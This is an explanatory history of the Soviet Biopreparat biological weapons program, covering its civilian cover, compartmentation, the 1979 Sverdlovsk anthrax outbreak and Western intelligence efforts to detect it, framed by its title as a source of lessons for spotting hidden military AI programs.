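# The defectors Pasechnik and Alibek and the discovery of Biopreparat, with its lessons for detecting hidden military AI programs

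## What was Biopreparat, and how did its civilian cover work?

Biopreparat was a Soviet organization, founded in 1973 or 1974, that developed biological weapons under the cover of a civilian biotechnology industry. It did make vaccines, pesticides and laboratory equipment, as it officially claimed, but it also did much of the research for the largest biological weapons program on record, in breach of a treaty the Soviet Union had helped to draft. Western governments learned its scale and purpose mainly from two senior defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief, left for the United States in 1992.

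Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet it came to light mainly through two of them, Pasechnik and Alibek. This was partly because the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect suspected facilities. The case matters beyond biology because a state could also hide other military work, including artificial intelligence, inside civilian industry.

### A treaty without inspectors

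The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Whether work with dangerous microbes is legal depends on its purpose. A state may keep and grow them for protective or other peaceful ends, such as making a vaccine, but growing the same microbes in the same building is illegal if the aim is to fill weapons. The treaty therefore bans offensive programs, which aim to produce weapons, but allows defensive ones, which work on vaccines, protective gear and detectors.

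Britain proposed the treaty with a draft that banned research and provided for on-site verification. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the Soviet Union and the United States removed both provisions when they negotiated the final wording. Under the final treaty, whether work was allowed depended on its intent, and there was no inspection system.

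Inspectors would have had a hard job anyway, because almost all the equipment, buildings and research in this field are dual use, meaning that they can serve both civilian and military ends. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a comparison of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, Smithson notes that a weapons maker could use the same equipment as a drug company or a dairy. Satellites can detect few distinguishing features on the buildings, and she thinks civilian and military sites are little easier to tell apart from inside. This limits technical means of detection, which are those that do not depend on a human source, such as satellite images, intercepted signals and sampling. Smithson still rejects the conclusion of many governments that the treaty cannot be monitored at all. She cites Iraq, where United Nations inspectors in the 1990s investigated a set of dual-use plants and compelled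 the government to admit that it had made biological weapons.

### Why Moscow signed and built at the same time

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program since 1928. By the late 1960s it was in poor shape, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two probable reasons. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology was decades behind because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and later Khrushchev, had kept genetics out of Soviet science until 1964. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, claimed that the military command considered ending the program.

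Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov rescued the Soviet biological weapons program. Ovchinnikov was a gifted biochemist who also had a career in the Communist Party, and in the early 1970s he became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. He saw the West moving ahead in genetic engineering, and he seems to have judged that generals would fund biology sooner than doctors would. He is credited with saying that ten medicines would win no money from the party, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. Several former weapons scientists thought Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the influence and the funds. Smirnov, his ally, had run the military's biological work since the 1950s and wanted it to survive.

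We know how the two prevailed only through insider testimony, meaning what defectors, whistleblowers, recruited agents or interviewed staff say about a program they know from within. A first-hand claim, about what the witness himself did or saw, is worth more than a second-hand one. Pasechnik reported that Ovchinnikov had sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, modeled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. But Pasechnik had never read the memorandum and knew only the gist, from friends in the Academy of Sciences. There are hardly any first-hand claims about the decision of the early 1970s, since even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow decisions at that level.

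Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg to the very end of 1971. Either way, Soviet leaders made it before they signed the BWC in April 1972.

There may have been other motives. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, faced opposition at home to his pursuit of better relations with Washington, and Zilinskas suggests that a large secret arms program gave him something to show his critics. Biopreparat's long-serving director, Yuri Kalinin, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage at a tiny fraction of the cost of other arms, according to Smithson. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China as the intended target. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the two historians' 2012 book, lists motive and purpose among the questions they left open.

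### The belief that the Americans were cheating

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons program, and reporters from several countries watched the destruction of the stocks. The Soviet government seemed unimpressed. In August 1972 its health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets theorized that the Pentagon had closed its own sites and moved the work into universities and private companies, an arrangement much like Biopreparat's own use of civilian institutions to hide weapons work.

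Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services saw enough raw reporting to know the claim was false, but had no need to tell those below them. He also says that Soviet military intelligence habitually inflated American capabilities, which helped the generals win money for their projects. Anyone without their own sources would have found these false reports difficult to dispute.

Meanwhile, from 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading material about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, Leitenberg writes, they also used a double agent (a spy who pretends to serve one side while working for the other) to send word that the United States was secretly continuing its biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The former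 intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff discussed the episode in a magazine article, *Polyakov's Run* (2000), which raises the question of whether the Americans had been a little too clever. The title refers to a Soviet general who secretly worked for them.

Historians disagree about whether the American messages influenced Moscow's decision. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Moscow already believed. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not swayed the decision. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and he noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the messages. The papers are weak evidence because they begin some fifteen years after the decision, so the interviews count for more. The timing counts against his conclusion,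 however, because the messages were sent during the same months that Moscow was deciding.

Still, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could have made their case without any double agent. Garthoff also found an archival reference to a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the American program, which still existed then. It seems most likely that the deception gave an extra argument to people who had already made up their minds.

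### Who paid, who worked, who else took part

The new program had four main parts: Biopreparat and the sites under the Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health. The 15th Directorate, a branch of the Ministry of Defense, oversaw all four. It funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work, but kept direct control of the weapons stockpiles and the main military plants. Biopreparat contributed research institutes, design bureaus and factories. Its employees called the Ministry of Defense "the Customer", according to Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999).

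Biopreparat's military customer was hard to find on an organization chart. Biopreparat formally reported first to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, and from the mid-1980s to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but its instructions came from the military. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, found that institutes under other civilian ministries also followed the directives of the military's 15th Directorate on weapons work.

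The list of other participants is long, and some of them are unexpected:

- The Ministry of Agriculture ran six sites for weapons against crops and livestock, with about 10,000 staff.
- The Ministry of Health had about a dozen institutes that looked for natural microbes of possible military interest, alongside their public health work.
- The Academy of Sciences lent four or five of its institutes for basic research.
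- The foreign trade ministry bought equipment abroad under false pretenses.
- The Ministry of Justice set aside special prosecutors, judges and courts for the program's legal business.
- The Ministry of Internal Affairs supplied prisoners to build the sites.

The state planning committee created a separate department, headed by a general, to handle Biopreparat's budget, because the authorities considered the sums too secret for the civilians who managed the rest of the economy. A hidden program of this size needs construction, purchasing, accounting and legal services, as any large employer does, and the Soviet state built a closed version of each.

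### How many people, and since when?

Smithson estimates that the whole program employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians in 40 to 50 facilities. Some 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, in just under 40 facilities, and about 15,000 for the 15th Directorate. Subtracting these and the 10,000 in agriculture leaves roughly 10,000 in the rest of the program.

Most of these figures come from insiders, especially Alibek, whose own numbers vary. Sources that repeat his numbers don't independently confirm them. His memoir puts more than 60,000 people in the program and some 30,000 in Biopreparat. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that he had been responsible for approximately 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* draws on him for a total of about 70,000, with some 40,000 in Biopreparat, of whom about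 9,000 were scientists and engineers. Part of the gap may come from the difference between everyone on Biopreparat's payroll and those who worked on weapons, a distinction the cover was meant to obscure. The figures are therefore reliable only as an order of magnitude.

Biopreparat's founding date is uncertain because it was established through both secret decrees and a civilian administrative order. Zilinskas describes a top secret edict of 1971 that ordered its creation. Alibek and Handelman date the founding to 1973, after a secret decree by Brezhnev that year, and Smithson also gives 1973. Other accounts use 1974, because in April of that year the civilian agency for the microbiological industry issued the order that set Biopreparat up as a working body. Two months later the agency began to transfer existing factories to it. An open edict that same year called for more biotechnology in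 medicine, farming and industry, which gave a new organization in the field a respectable reason to exist.

### The cover, layer by layer

A cover story is the false civilian or defensive explanation that officials prepare for a site or activity. Biopreparat had several layers of cover stories, and the outermost was mostly true.

The Omutninsk complex in the forests of western Russia, where Alibek began work in 1975, officially manufactured pesticides and other farm chemicals. It really did make pesticide, and a visitor on a normal day would have seen a working civilian factory. More than ten thousand people lived and worked there. Children played near the school, and the guards at the gate never wore uniforms. The workers who made the pesticide did not know that the young graduates beside them were training for weapons work. Several Biopreparat plants were "mobilization" facilities, which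 made ordinary goods in peacetime and stood ready to switch to weapons if war approached. Others sold veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad.

Besides its products, Biopreparat had a cover story, which Soviet officials called a "legend". Every secret activity had one, Zilinskas explains, and it always described the work as peaceful or defensive. If an outsider heard of research on a dangerous virus, the legend was that the institute was developing a vaccine. The cleverest version borrowed the real secret assignment of the Soviet Union's anti-plague institutes, which was to prepare defenses against biological attack. When a local official grew curious about the institute in his district, he was told that its work was defensive and therefore secret, which explained the fences and the secrecy as well as the microbes.

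The staff also had cover identities. Alibek, an army officer, carried two internal passports, one showing his rank and the other listing him as a civilian employee. On his first night at Omutninsk, his commander reprimanded him for arriving in uniform. Institutes used post office box numbers as names, so a letter of assignment did not reveal the institute's location or purpose. Many scientists lived in remote closed towns that did not appear on maps.

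Inside the fence the main protection was compartmentation, the practice of telling each worker only what the job requires. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of access, each with its own account of what the work was for:

| Level | What the scientist learned |
|---|---|
| First | An ordinary research job, with orders not to talk to neighboring laboratories |
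| Second | The research serves only to defend against an aggressive American program |
| Third | The work is offensive, with an overview of some weapons projects |
| Fourth | Details of specific weapons programs and some of the links between them |

Scientists signed a secrecy pledge at every level, and few knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. In some places the managers did not know either. Alibek and Handelman describe an institute in Vilnius whose officials did not know that other sites were using its research for weapons work. The secrecy rules were stricter than those for nuclear weapons because, according to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union could admit to having nuclear weapons, but this program was about to become illegal.

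Alibek's own induction followed these steps less neatly. The recruiter who came to his medical school spoke of "biological defense", and Alibek assumed this was not the whole truth. By his own account, he was twenty-five and flattered, and he let it pass. At Omutninsk, a KGB officer met each newcomer alone. The officer told Alibek that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and that "we believe that the Americans are lying." The talk lasted five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again. All the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard the same message in KGB briefings, though some found the briefings crude. Whatever the leadership believed about the United States, the accusation gave lower-level staff a reason to carry on.

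Despite compartmentation, Biopreparat's scientists learned a good deal from military colleagues while working or relaxing with them. Alibek found that a cigarette break with visiting colonels could teach him more than a month of memos. Much of what historians now know about the military side comes from what insiders heard from one another in this way.

It was hard to get any of this information out of the country. Censors with staff inside the Ministry of Defense, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences reviewed everything before publication, and only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. The KGB's Third Main Directorate guarded the sites and watched the people in them, and its regional branches also handled camouflage and disinformation. Biopreparat's headquarters was a former vodka merchant's mansion on a side street in Moscow. When a car with American diplomatic plates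 once stopped outside, KGB guards watched it from indoors until it drove off, and the staff talked about it for days.

Privileges, as well as fear, helped keep scientists quiet. Top scientists had good pay, access to special shops and holidays in reserved resorts, and they stood to lose all of it. According to Smithson, many objected to the work in private but felt they could not quit without extreme consequences. In a more open country, one of them might have become a whistleblower, but Soviet scientists had no free press or independent members of parliament to turn to. Their remaining option was to defect, which was possible only for the few who were allowed to travel, and no senior figure managed to do so until 1989.

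## What did Western intelligence know before 1989?

American analysts suspected the Soviet Union of developing biological weapons from the early 1950s, but for almost four decades they had no senior insider to help them. They relied on overhead photographs, intercepted signals, Soviet scientific journals and émigrés' accounts. By 1986 the US government was publicly and correctly accusing Moscow of breaking the BWC, but it described a military program at military sites and did not identify Biopreparat as a weapons network.

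American confidence that the Soviets had a biological weapons program rose and fell. *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW in the Event of Attacks upon the US*, an intelligence estimate for 1951 to 1954, called it "highly probable" that the Soviets had an extensive program. In 1965, two analysts wrote that there was no firm evidence of any offensive program.

### The island in the Aral Sea

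In *The Enigma of Soviet BW* (biological warfare), Lexow and Hoptman described how their colleagues had searched for a Soviet program. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had probably built one, because the Soviets knew about Japan's wartime program and the large American one, which was public knowledge. The analysts therefore combed Soviet journals for medical research that went beyond the needs of public health, and for gaps that a censor might have left. They also studied communist propaganda about American germ warfare, in case the propagandists knew more about the subject than they should. The analysts found evidence of preparations to defend against a biological attack, but nothing definite on mounting one.

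The best lead was Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea in Soviet Central Asia. It came from a 1951 report by Hirsch, a former German intelligence officer, who drew on German wartime files. Hirsch wrote that the Soviets had moved their biological field trials to the island in 1936 because the earlier test ground was too close to a town. Most of his report was about chemical weapons, and because much of that part agreed with what American intelligence already knew, analysts gave the biological part some credit too. This was weak corroboration, since his files on biological weapons could have been less reliable than those on chemical weapons.

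The analysts then learned whatever they could about the region. The CIA's *Geographic Intelligence Report Ostrov Vozrozhdeniya* surveyed the island's geography to help judge whether it would make a suitable test area. Other analysts looked into fishing, transport and the weather. Lexow and Hoptman thought that some of the analysts knew the area better than its inhabitants did. Two clandestine reports mentioned security measures to keep people off the island but contained nothing about what was on it.

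High-altitude photographs in 1957 finally showed more than 150 buildings in two groups. One group looked like a headquarters and housing area, with barracks for about 1,400 people. The other stood inside a high wall and looked like a work area. Tracks led from it to five spots, each with a tower and one or two small buildings.

The photo interpreters immediately took this for a biological test site, since the island had been on the list of suspects for years. On reflection, three things did not fit:

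- The apparent measuring grids were small and unclear, unlike those at American proving grounds or at the Soviet chemical one.
- There was no proper airstrip, and no other sign of the aircraft that such tests would need.
- A smaller island with some 35 buildings lay a few miles downwind.

The analysts also rejected the alternatives, including a missile site, a fish-processing plant, a prison and a training school for the secret police. A second set of photographs in 1959 showed new buildings but gave no further clue. The analysts were certain only that the layout was military.

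The Ministry of Defense did use the island for open-air tests, as Smithson describes. Lexow and Hoptman's caution about the photographs was still reasonable, because the features that troubled them did count against its being a test site. Their broader argument was weaker. They reasoned that an advanced Soviet program should have come to light since the war, as the nuclear and chemical programs had, and that analysts should now think in terms of limited activity. But a lack of evidence means little when collection is poor, and they complained in the same article that it was. They asked for "more emphasis on covert penetration," which presumably meant recruiting people with access.

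### The estimate of 1969

On 13 February 1969, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint judgment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on Soviet chemical and biological capabilities, according to the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimates Published During 1969* (1970). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had requested it for the Army, and it replaced a 1964 biological estimate, according to the CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969).

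In the text, which *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* reprints, the agencies were more suspicious than Lexow and Hoptman had been. They wrote that in earlier years public health or defense could account for virtually all the evidence, "but recent evidence points to the development of BW weapons." Much of their evidence came from Soviet research. Military scientists had done most of the work on certain combinations of vaccines that had little relevance to Soviet public health. Some studies of airborne infection made sense only if the researchers had biological warfare in mind, and the agencies could find no other satisfactory explanation for one line of work on a toxin. They also drew on Soviet military documents, which mostly concerned defense against an expected NATO attack.

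The agencies thought it "highly unlikely" that the Soviets would include biological weapons in an initial strategic attack. Soviet writers treated the weapons as a matter for tight political control, the Soviet population was itself vulnerable to them, and their delayed and unpredictable effects made them of doubtful value on many battlefields. The agencies thought later use in a general war was possible, and there was some evidence that Moscow might authorize front commanders to use the weapons if Warsaw Pact forces were being driven back.

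The same document shows that the agencies knew much less about Soviet biological weapons than about chemical ones. They estimated the chemical stockpile at roughly 275,000 tons, warned that this might be too high, and dated the production of several chemical agents to within a few years. They had too little evidence to estimate the types or quantities of biological weapons. They had glimpsed the older Soviet biological program, before the revival that produced Biopreparat.

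President Nixon's staff reviewed American policy on these weapons later that year. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) lists the need for better intelligence on other countries' programs among the points on which the reviewers agreed. Declassified reports in The Black Vault's collection *Medical Intelligence International Biological / Chemical Weapons Assessments* show that some routine work went on. They include a DIA study of Soviet tissue culture from August 1969 and a survey of Europe's communist countries from March 1973, about when Moscow was setting up Biopreparat. But the subject came to presidents' attention only because of an accident.

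### An epidemic in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Sverdlovsk was a restricted military area, and the outside world heard nothing about it for half a year. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces what happened next through declassified documents.

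The first public report of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with close ties to Soviet émigrés. It was short and vague, describing a germ accident somewhere in Russia that had killed thousands. Early in 1980 the paper reported that an explosion at a secret military installation near Sverdlovsk had released anthrax in April 1979 and killed about a thousand people. British and West German newspapers then covered the story.

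By 15 October 1979 the CIA had its own émigré source, who reported 40 to 60 deaths. Its analysts knew of a suspect installation in the city, but at first they treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. They thought it would be surprising if the Soviets were working with an agent for which they had no effective vaccine or antidote. Two weeks later the DIA added reports of a military quarantine in mid-May, but it also found nothing conclusive.

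Analysts then went back to the satellite images and intercepts from the spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, had visited. The US government had collected this material months earlier, but its analysts saw its significance only after émigrés told them where and when to look. This is the clearest case before 1989 of analysts combining human sources with technical intelligence.

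Within weeks the analysis changed in tone. In an undated memorandum from about this time, the CIA called the evidence for a weapons-related accident circumstantial but "compelling". In early March the DIA wrote of an illegal store of biological agents and probable weapons development or production in Sverdlovsk. It had learned that many victims worked at a ceramics factory next to the military site.

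### The assessment of March 1980

The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee set out the agencies' joint view in its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department sent to its diplomats in Moscow and Geneva on 15 March 1980. The committee concluded that the disease was probably pulmonary anthrax, which people catch by inhaling spores, and that it came from an accident at the military facility. The number of victims suggested more infectious material than any peaceful purpose would require. The committee also noted that Soviet officials had kept quiet about this outbreak, although they usually announced natural epidemics. It considered other explanations, including a mishap in vaccine testing or production, and found that none fitted.

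Much of this rested on informants. Censors have deleted their identities from the released text, but the committee described their information as technically accurate and consistent on the time, the place and the link to a military facility. According to Wampler and Blanton, most of the intelligence consisted of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. In a DIA cable from that July, for example, two dentists passed on what doctor friends in Sverdlovsk had told them. Agreement between such informants is good evidence only if they did not hear the story from one another, and they might have been repeating a rumor that had gone around the city.

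The committee still found a "high probability" that the Soviets had an active biological warfare program at the site. The State Department dissented, agreeing that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but seeing no adequate evidence of current production. By October 1981 a working group under the same committee had moved toward the State Department's position. According to an Army summary from that month, the group thought it highly probable that the Soviets still had some anthrax for military purposes, but only "possible" that a program was still active at Sverdlovsk.

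### The meat story and its defenders

The Soviet government replied that people had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax was endemic among livestock in the region, and people who eat infected meat can develop intestinal anthrax. On 24 March 1980 the state news agency Tass published an article called "A Germ of Lying," which accused Washington of spreading the allegations about Sverdlovsk to speed up the arms race. The State Department asked for confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists from the two countries. The Soviets would not let outside investigators into the city.

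Soviet officials changed the details of their explanation for the 1979 anthrax outbreak over the years. In 1979 and 1980 they admitted to no deaths, or to very few among people who had eaten bad meat in a restaurant, according to Einsel (1988), *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum from the National Intelligence Council to the CIA's deputy director. In 1986 they gave a much fuller account, in which contaminated feed had infected livestock, traders had sold the meat on the black market, and 64 of 79 patients had died. They claimed that all the cases were intestinal and that no soldiers had fallen ill.

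Einsel found the infected-meat explanation hard to reconcile with the Soviets' own figures. Two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. This pattern would be much less surprising if people had caught the disease at work than if families had shared infected meat. The Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year. In May 1988, CIA analysts recorded the Soviet explanation for why most victims were men, which was that the head of the household always got the largest portion and that drinking had given men ulcers and gastritis that made them more susceptible.

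The best-known skeptic of the American case was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. The CIA had asked him to look at the evidence. Its analysts were puzzled that people went on dying for nearly two months, much longer than they expected after a single release. They supposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and that later ones had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Meselson pointed out that the reports contained no evidence of intestinal cases, which made him doubt the sources and their medical expertise. He also heard from an American professor, fluent in Russian, who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April and noticed nothing unusual.

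There were other reasons to hesitate. Some scientists noted that even a real leak might have come from defensive research, which the BWC allows. The same intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and in February 1982 they judged that Soviet involvement best explained all the evidence. Investigations that Meselson took part in eventually helped show that the charge was unsubstantiated.

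Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet health officials in Moscow in 1986, and afterwards told American officials that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together," though he wanted to check it. The State Department thought he had failed to ask tough questions. In April 1988 he brought Soviet doctors to Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they presented autopsy data, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He was wrong about the cause, but his criticism of second-hand testimony was fair, and he kept asking for the on-site investigation that eventually disproved the Soviet explanation.

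### How investigators settled the cause

Soviet journalists reopened the case in 1990. In August the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* blamed an accident at the military base and called for a legislative inquiry. Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In February 1992, as Russia's president, he privately told President George Bush that the Americans had been right about Sverdlovsk, and in May he said in an interview that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility.

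Yeltsin was repeating what others had told him, so his statement did not establish how people had become infected. Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992, and again in August 1993, to find out. Autopsy slides showed damage between the lungs that is characteristic of inhalation anthrax. The team used interviews, lists and documents to map where the victims had been, and compared the map with wind records. They also had forgotten studies from the 1950s, which showed that inhaled anthrax may take weeks to cause symptoms. A single release could therefore explain the late deaths in the two-month epidemic, without the contaminated cattle that American analysts had used to account for them.

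Meselson and his colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat sold on a black market would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. The narrow zone also helps explain the professor's testimony, since someone living elsewhere in the city could easily have seen nothing.

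The size of the release is still in dispute. Meselson estimated it at between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American military experts insisted that it was far larger, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old US program, said that he and others "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Russia's Ministry of Defense has not accepted that an accident at the institute was the cause. In 1998 one of its generals said that he had used a computer to test three explanations: an accident at the institute, a natural epidemic, and sabotage meant to discredit the institute. He said that sabotage had scored highest.

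### The booklet of 1986

American officials made their fullest public case while the dispute was still open, in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986). The DIA wrote the booklet to meet requests for unclassified information from Congress, the armed forces and the public. Its director, Leonard Perroots, conceded in the foreword that violations were very hard to identify because disease research is dual-use. But the agency was sure that the Soviets had gone "far beyond" what the treaties allowed and were developing and producing agents. It also reported seeing no reduction in offensive work since the BWC came into force.

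Readers had to take much of this on trust, because the DIA explained its reasoning at length only for Sverdlovsk. There it relied on reports of mass casualties, heavy military involvement and aircraft spraying roofs. It was right about the main point, that anthrax had escaped into the air from a military facility. But the DIA attributed the release to a probable explosion, whereas people from the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

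The casualty figures were too high as well. The DIA passed on reports that hundreds had died within seven to ten days, and that there might have been 1,000 or more cases in the following weeks. Wampler and Blanton give a minimum of 68 deaths.

| Date of figure | Origin | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Émigré newspaper in Frankfurt | Thousands |
| October 1979 | Émigré source of the CIA and DIA | 40 to 60 |
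| Early 1980 | Émigré newspaper in Frankfurt | About 1,000 |
| About September 1980 | US Air Force summary | 200 to 2,000 |
| 1986 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Hundreds |
| 1986 and 1988 | Soviet officials | 64 |
| 2001 | Wampler and Blanton | At least 68 |

One of the earliest émigré accounts was therefore closer to the true death toll than almost every later report, and American estimates grew less accurate as reports accumulated. By 1986 the Soviet officials were giving nearly the right number of deaths but lying about the cause. The DIA had identified the cause correctly, but its death toll was several times too high. This error mattered because analysts had used the number of casualties to argue that the release was too large to have come from defensive research.

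Beyond Sverdlovsk, the DIA was right that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC, that the Ministry of Defense ran weapons sites, and that the military was using modern biotechnology to develop new agents. It also marked Vozrozhdeniye Island on a map, but still only as a "candidate" test installation, 21 years after Lexow and Hoptman had left open whether the island was a test site.

The DIA was less accurate about how the program was organized. It said that the Chemical Troops, who prepared Soviet units to fight on contaminated ground, oversaw the development, testing and storage of biological weapons, but that role belonged mainly to the 15th Directorate. It stressed use on "the tactical battlefield" and illustrated this with helicopters. It also wrote that the Ministry of Defense had established and controlled the large production sites the agency had identified, but many of the program's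 plants belonged to Biopreparat.

The agency twice came close to discovering the program's civilian side. It reported that the Ministry of Defense paid for and used much of the expertise at several microbiological institutes, for both offensive and defensive work. It also noted that Moscow had made biotechnology a top priority in 1974, but it believed that the new industry was civilian and that the military was borrowing its technology, a mistake Pasechnik corrected in 1989.

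### Did the secret estimates go further?

The secret material on Sverdlovsk did go further. Einsel wrote in 1988 that the Soviet account did not fit all the intelligence available to the government, but that officials could say little in public beyond what was in the booklet. The evidence on the wider program is thinner. A DIA cable of April 1982 passed on reports that teachers and students in the biochemical department of a Moscow medical school had links with biological warfare work in Sverdlovsk. This hinted at civilian involvement, but it concerned only one department and pointed to a military site already under suspicion. Biopreparat does not appear in Wampler and Blanton's summaries of the documents from before 1989. Some of those documents are heavily censored, however, so someone in Washington may still have heard of it.

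A later document suggests that someone may have known the name Biopreparat before 1989. An unsigned memorandum in the State Department's files describes how Moscow began in the 1970s to move weapons research into new and existing civilian institutions under a special directorate called Biopreparat. The memorandum's author had spent years gathering information from former Soviet citizens who had taken part in the program. But the department's records date the memorandum to September 1992, three years after Pasechnik defected, and Wampler and Blanton's summary does not indicate when the author first heard the name.

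## Why did intelligence miss the scale and the civilian network?

American intelligence had partly identified the civilian network by 1985, four years before Pasechnik defected. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a secret memorandum written jointly by several agencies, covered Soviet attempts to apply modern biotechnology to biological and chemical warfare (BCW). According to the memorandum, classified institutes across the Soviet Union were reportedly to do the research. If Moscow wanted weapons in quantity, selected plants in the microbiological industry, which normally made civilian goods, could probably switch to producing them within days or weeks. This description broadly matches Biopreparat's institutes and mobilization plants.

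The released text doesn't name the network or give any numbers for it. Censors removed nearly all of the main discussion, so the original may have contained more. But the analysts excluded traditional biological weapons from the memorandum's scope, so they were not trying to measure the whole program. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helped coordinate the memorandum, treated the new biotechnology industry as civilian in its public booklet a year later. The agency may have been protecting a source rather than making a mistake.

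People who speak of the intelligence failure over Biopreparat may mean that Western analysts failed to suspect the program, failed to prove that it existed, or failed to persuade the officials who would have had to act. The usual explanations fit some of these failures much better than others.

Western intelligence agencies mostly did suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. American agencies suspected one in the early 1950s, doubted it in 1965 and suspected it again from 1969. In Frontline's television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, who served on Britain's Defense Intelligence Staff from 1987, recalls that by the mid-to-late 1980s the staff firmly believed there was a substantial clandestine offensive program. Suspicion was probably weakest from 1973 to 1979, when Moscow was building Biopreparat. Few assessments from those years have become public, and only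 the Sverdlovsk epidemic brought the subject back to presidents' attention.

### What can a building show?

In *The Dead Hand*, a history of the end of the Cold War arms race, Hoffman (2010) reports Davis's view that the methods used to count missile silos were virtually useless against biological weapons. "A building is a building at the end of the day," Davis told him. An analyst might notice a strange feature from above but could not tell what people were doing inside.

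The Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan also had a civilian label. Western and Russian experts have called it the Soviet Union's main factory for biological weapons, according to NTI's profile of the site, *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”*. It formally came under the Main Administration of Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency, but the military ran it through Biopreparat. An analyst who gave up on the photographs and tried to trace the plant's owner would have found an agency that dealt in ordinary industrial products.

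Soviet officials evidently counted on this ambiguity. In July 1989 Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, met a Politburo commission to discuss preparing for foreign inspectors. The equipment would stay in place for the time being because it was "multi-purpose" and could make medicines, and Kalinin said inspectors would be told it was for vaccines. Hoffman draws on handwritten notes by Vitaly Katayev, a party official, which are fragmentary but clear on this point.

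Analysts could also see a structure and mistake its use in fields other than biology. Near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, the Soviets were building a radar with a receiver nearly thirty stories tall. The Reagan administration said it was for directing a battle against incoming missiles, and Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Three members of Congress went inside in September 1987 and doubted both explanations. The building lacked the protection against a nuclear blast that a battle radar would need. They thought it was probably an early-warning radar that faced the wrong way, which was still a treaty violation. The visitors could infer a likely purpose from the shape and strength of the unfinished building, but Smithson points out that walking through a biological plant is much less conclusive.

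Analysts could, however, correctly suspect weapons work even when a building's purpose was ambiguous. By 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified several large production sites, and the joint memorandum of 1985 had described civilian plants that could convert to weapons production. But analysts could not rule out the innocent explanation, so dual use best explains why they failed to prove their suspicions.

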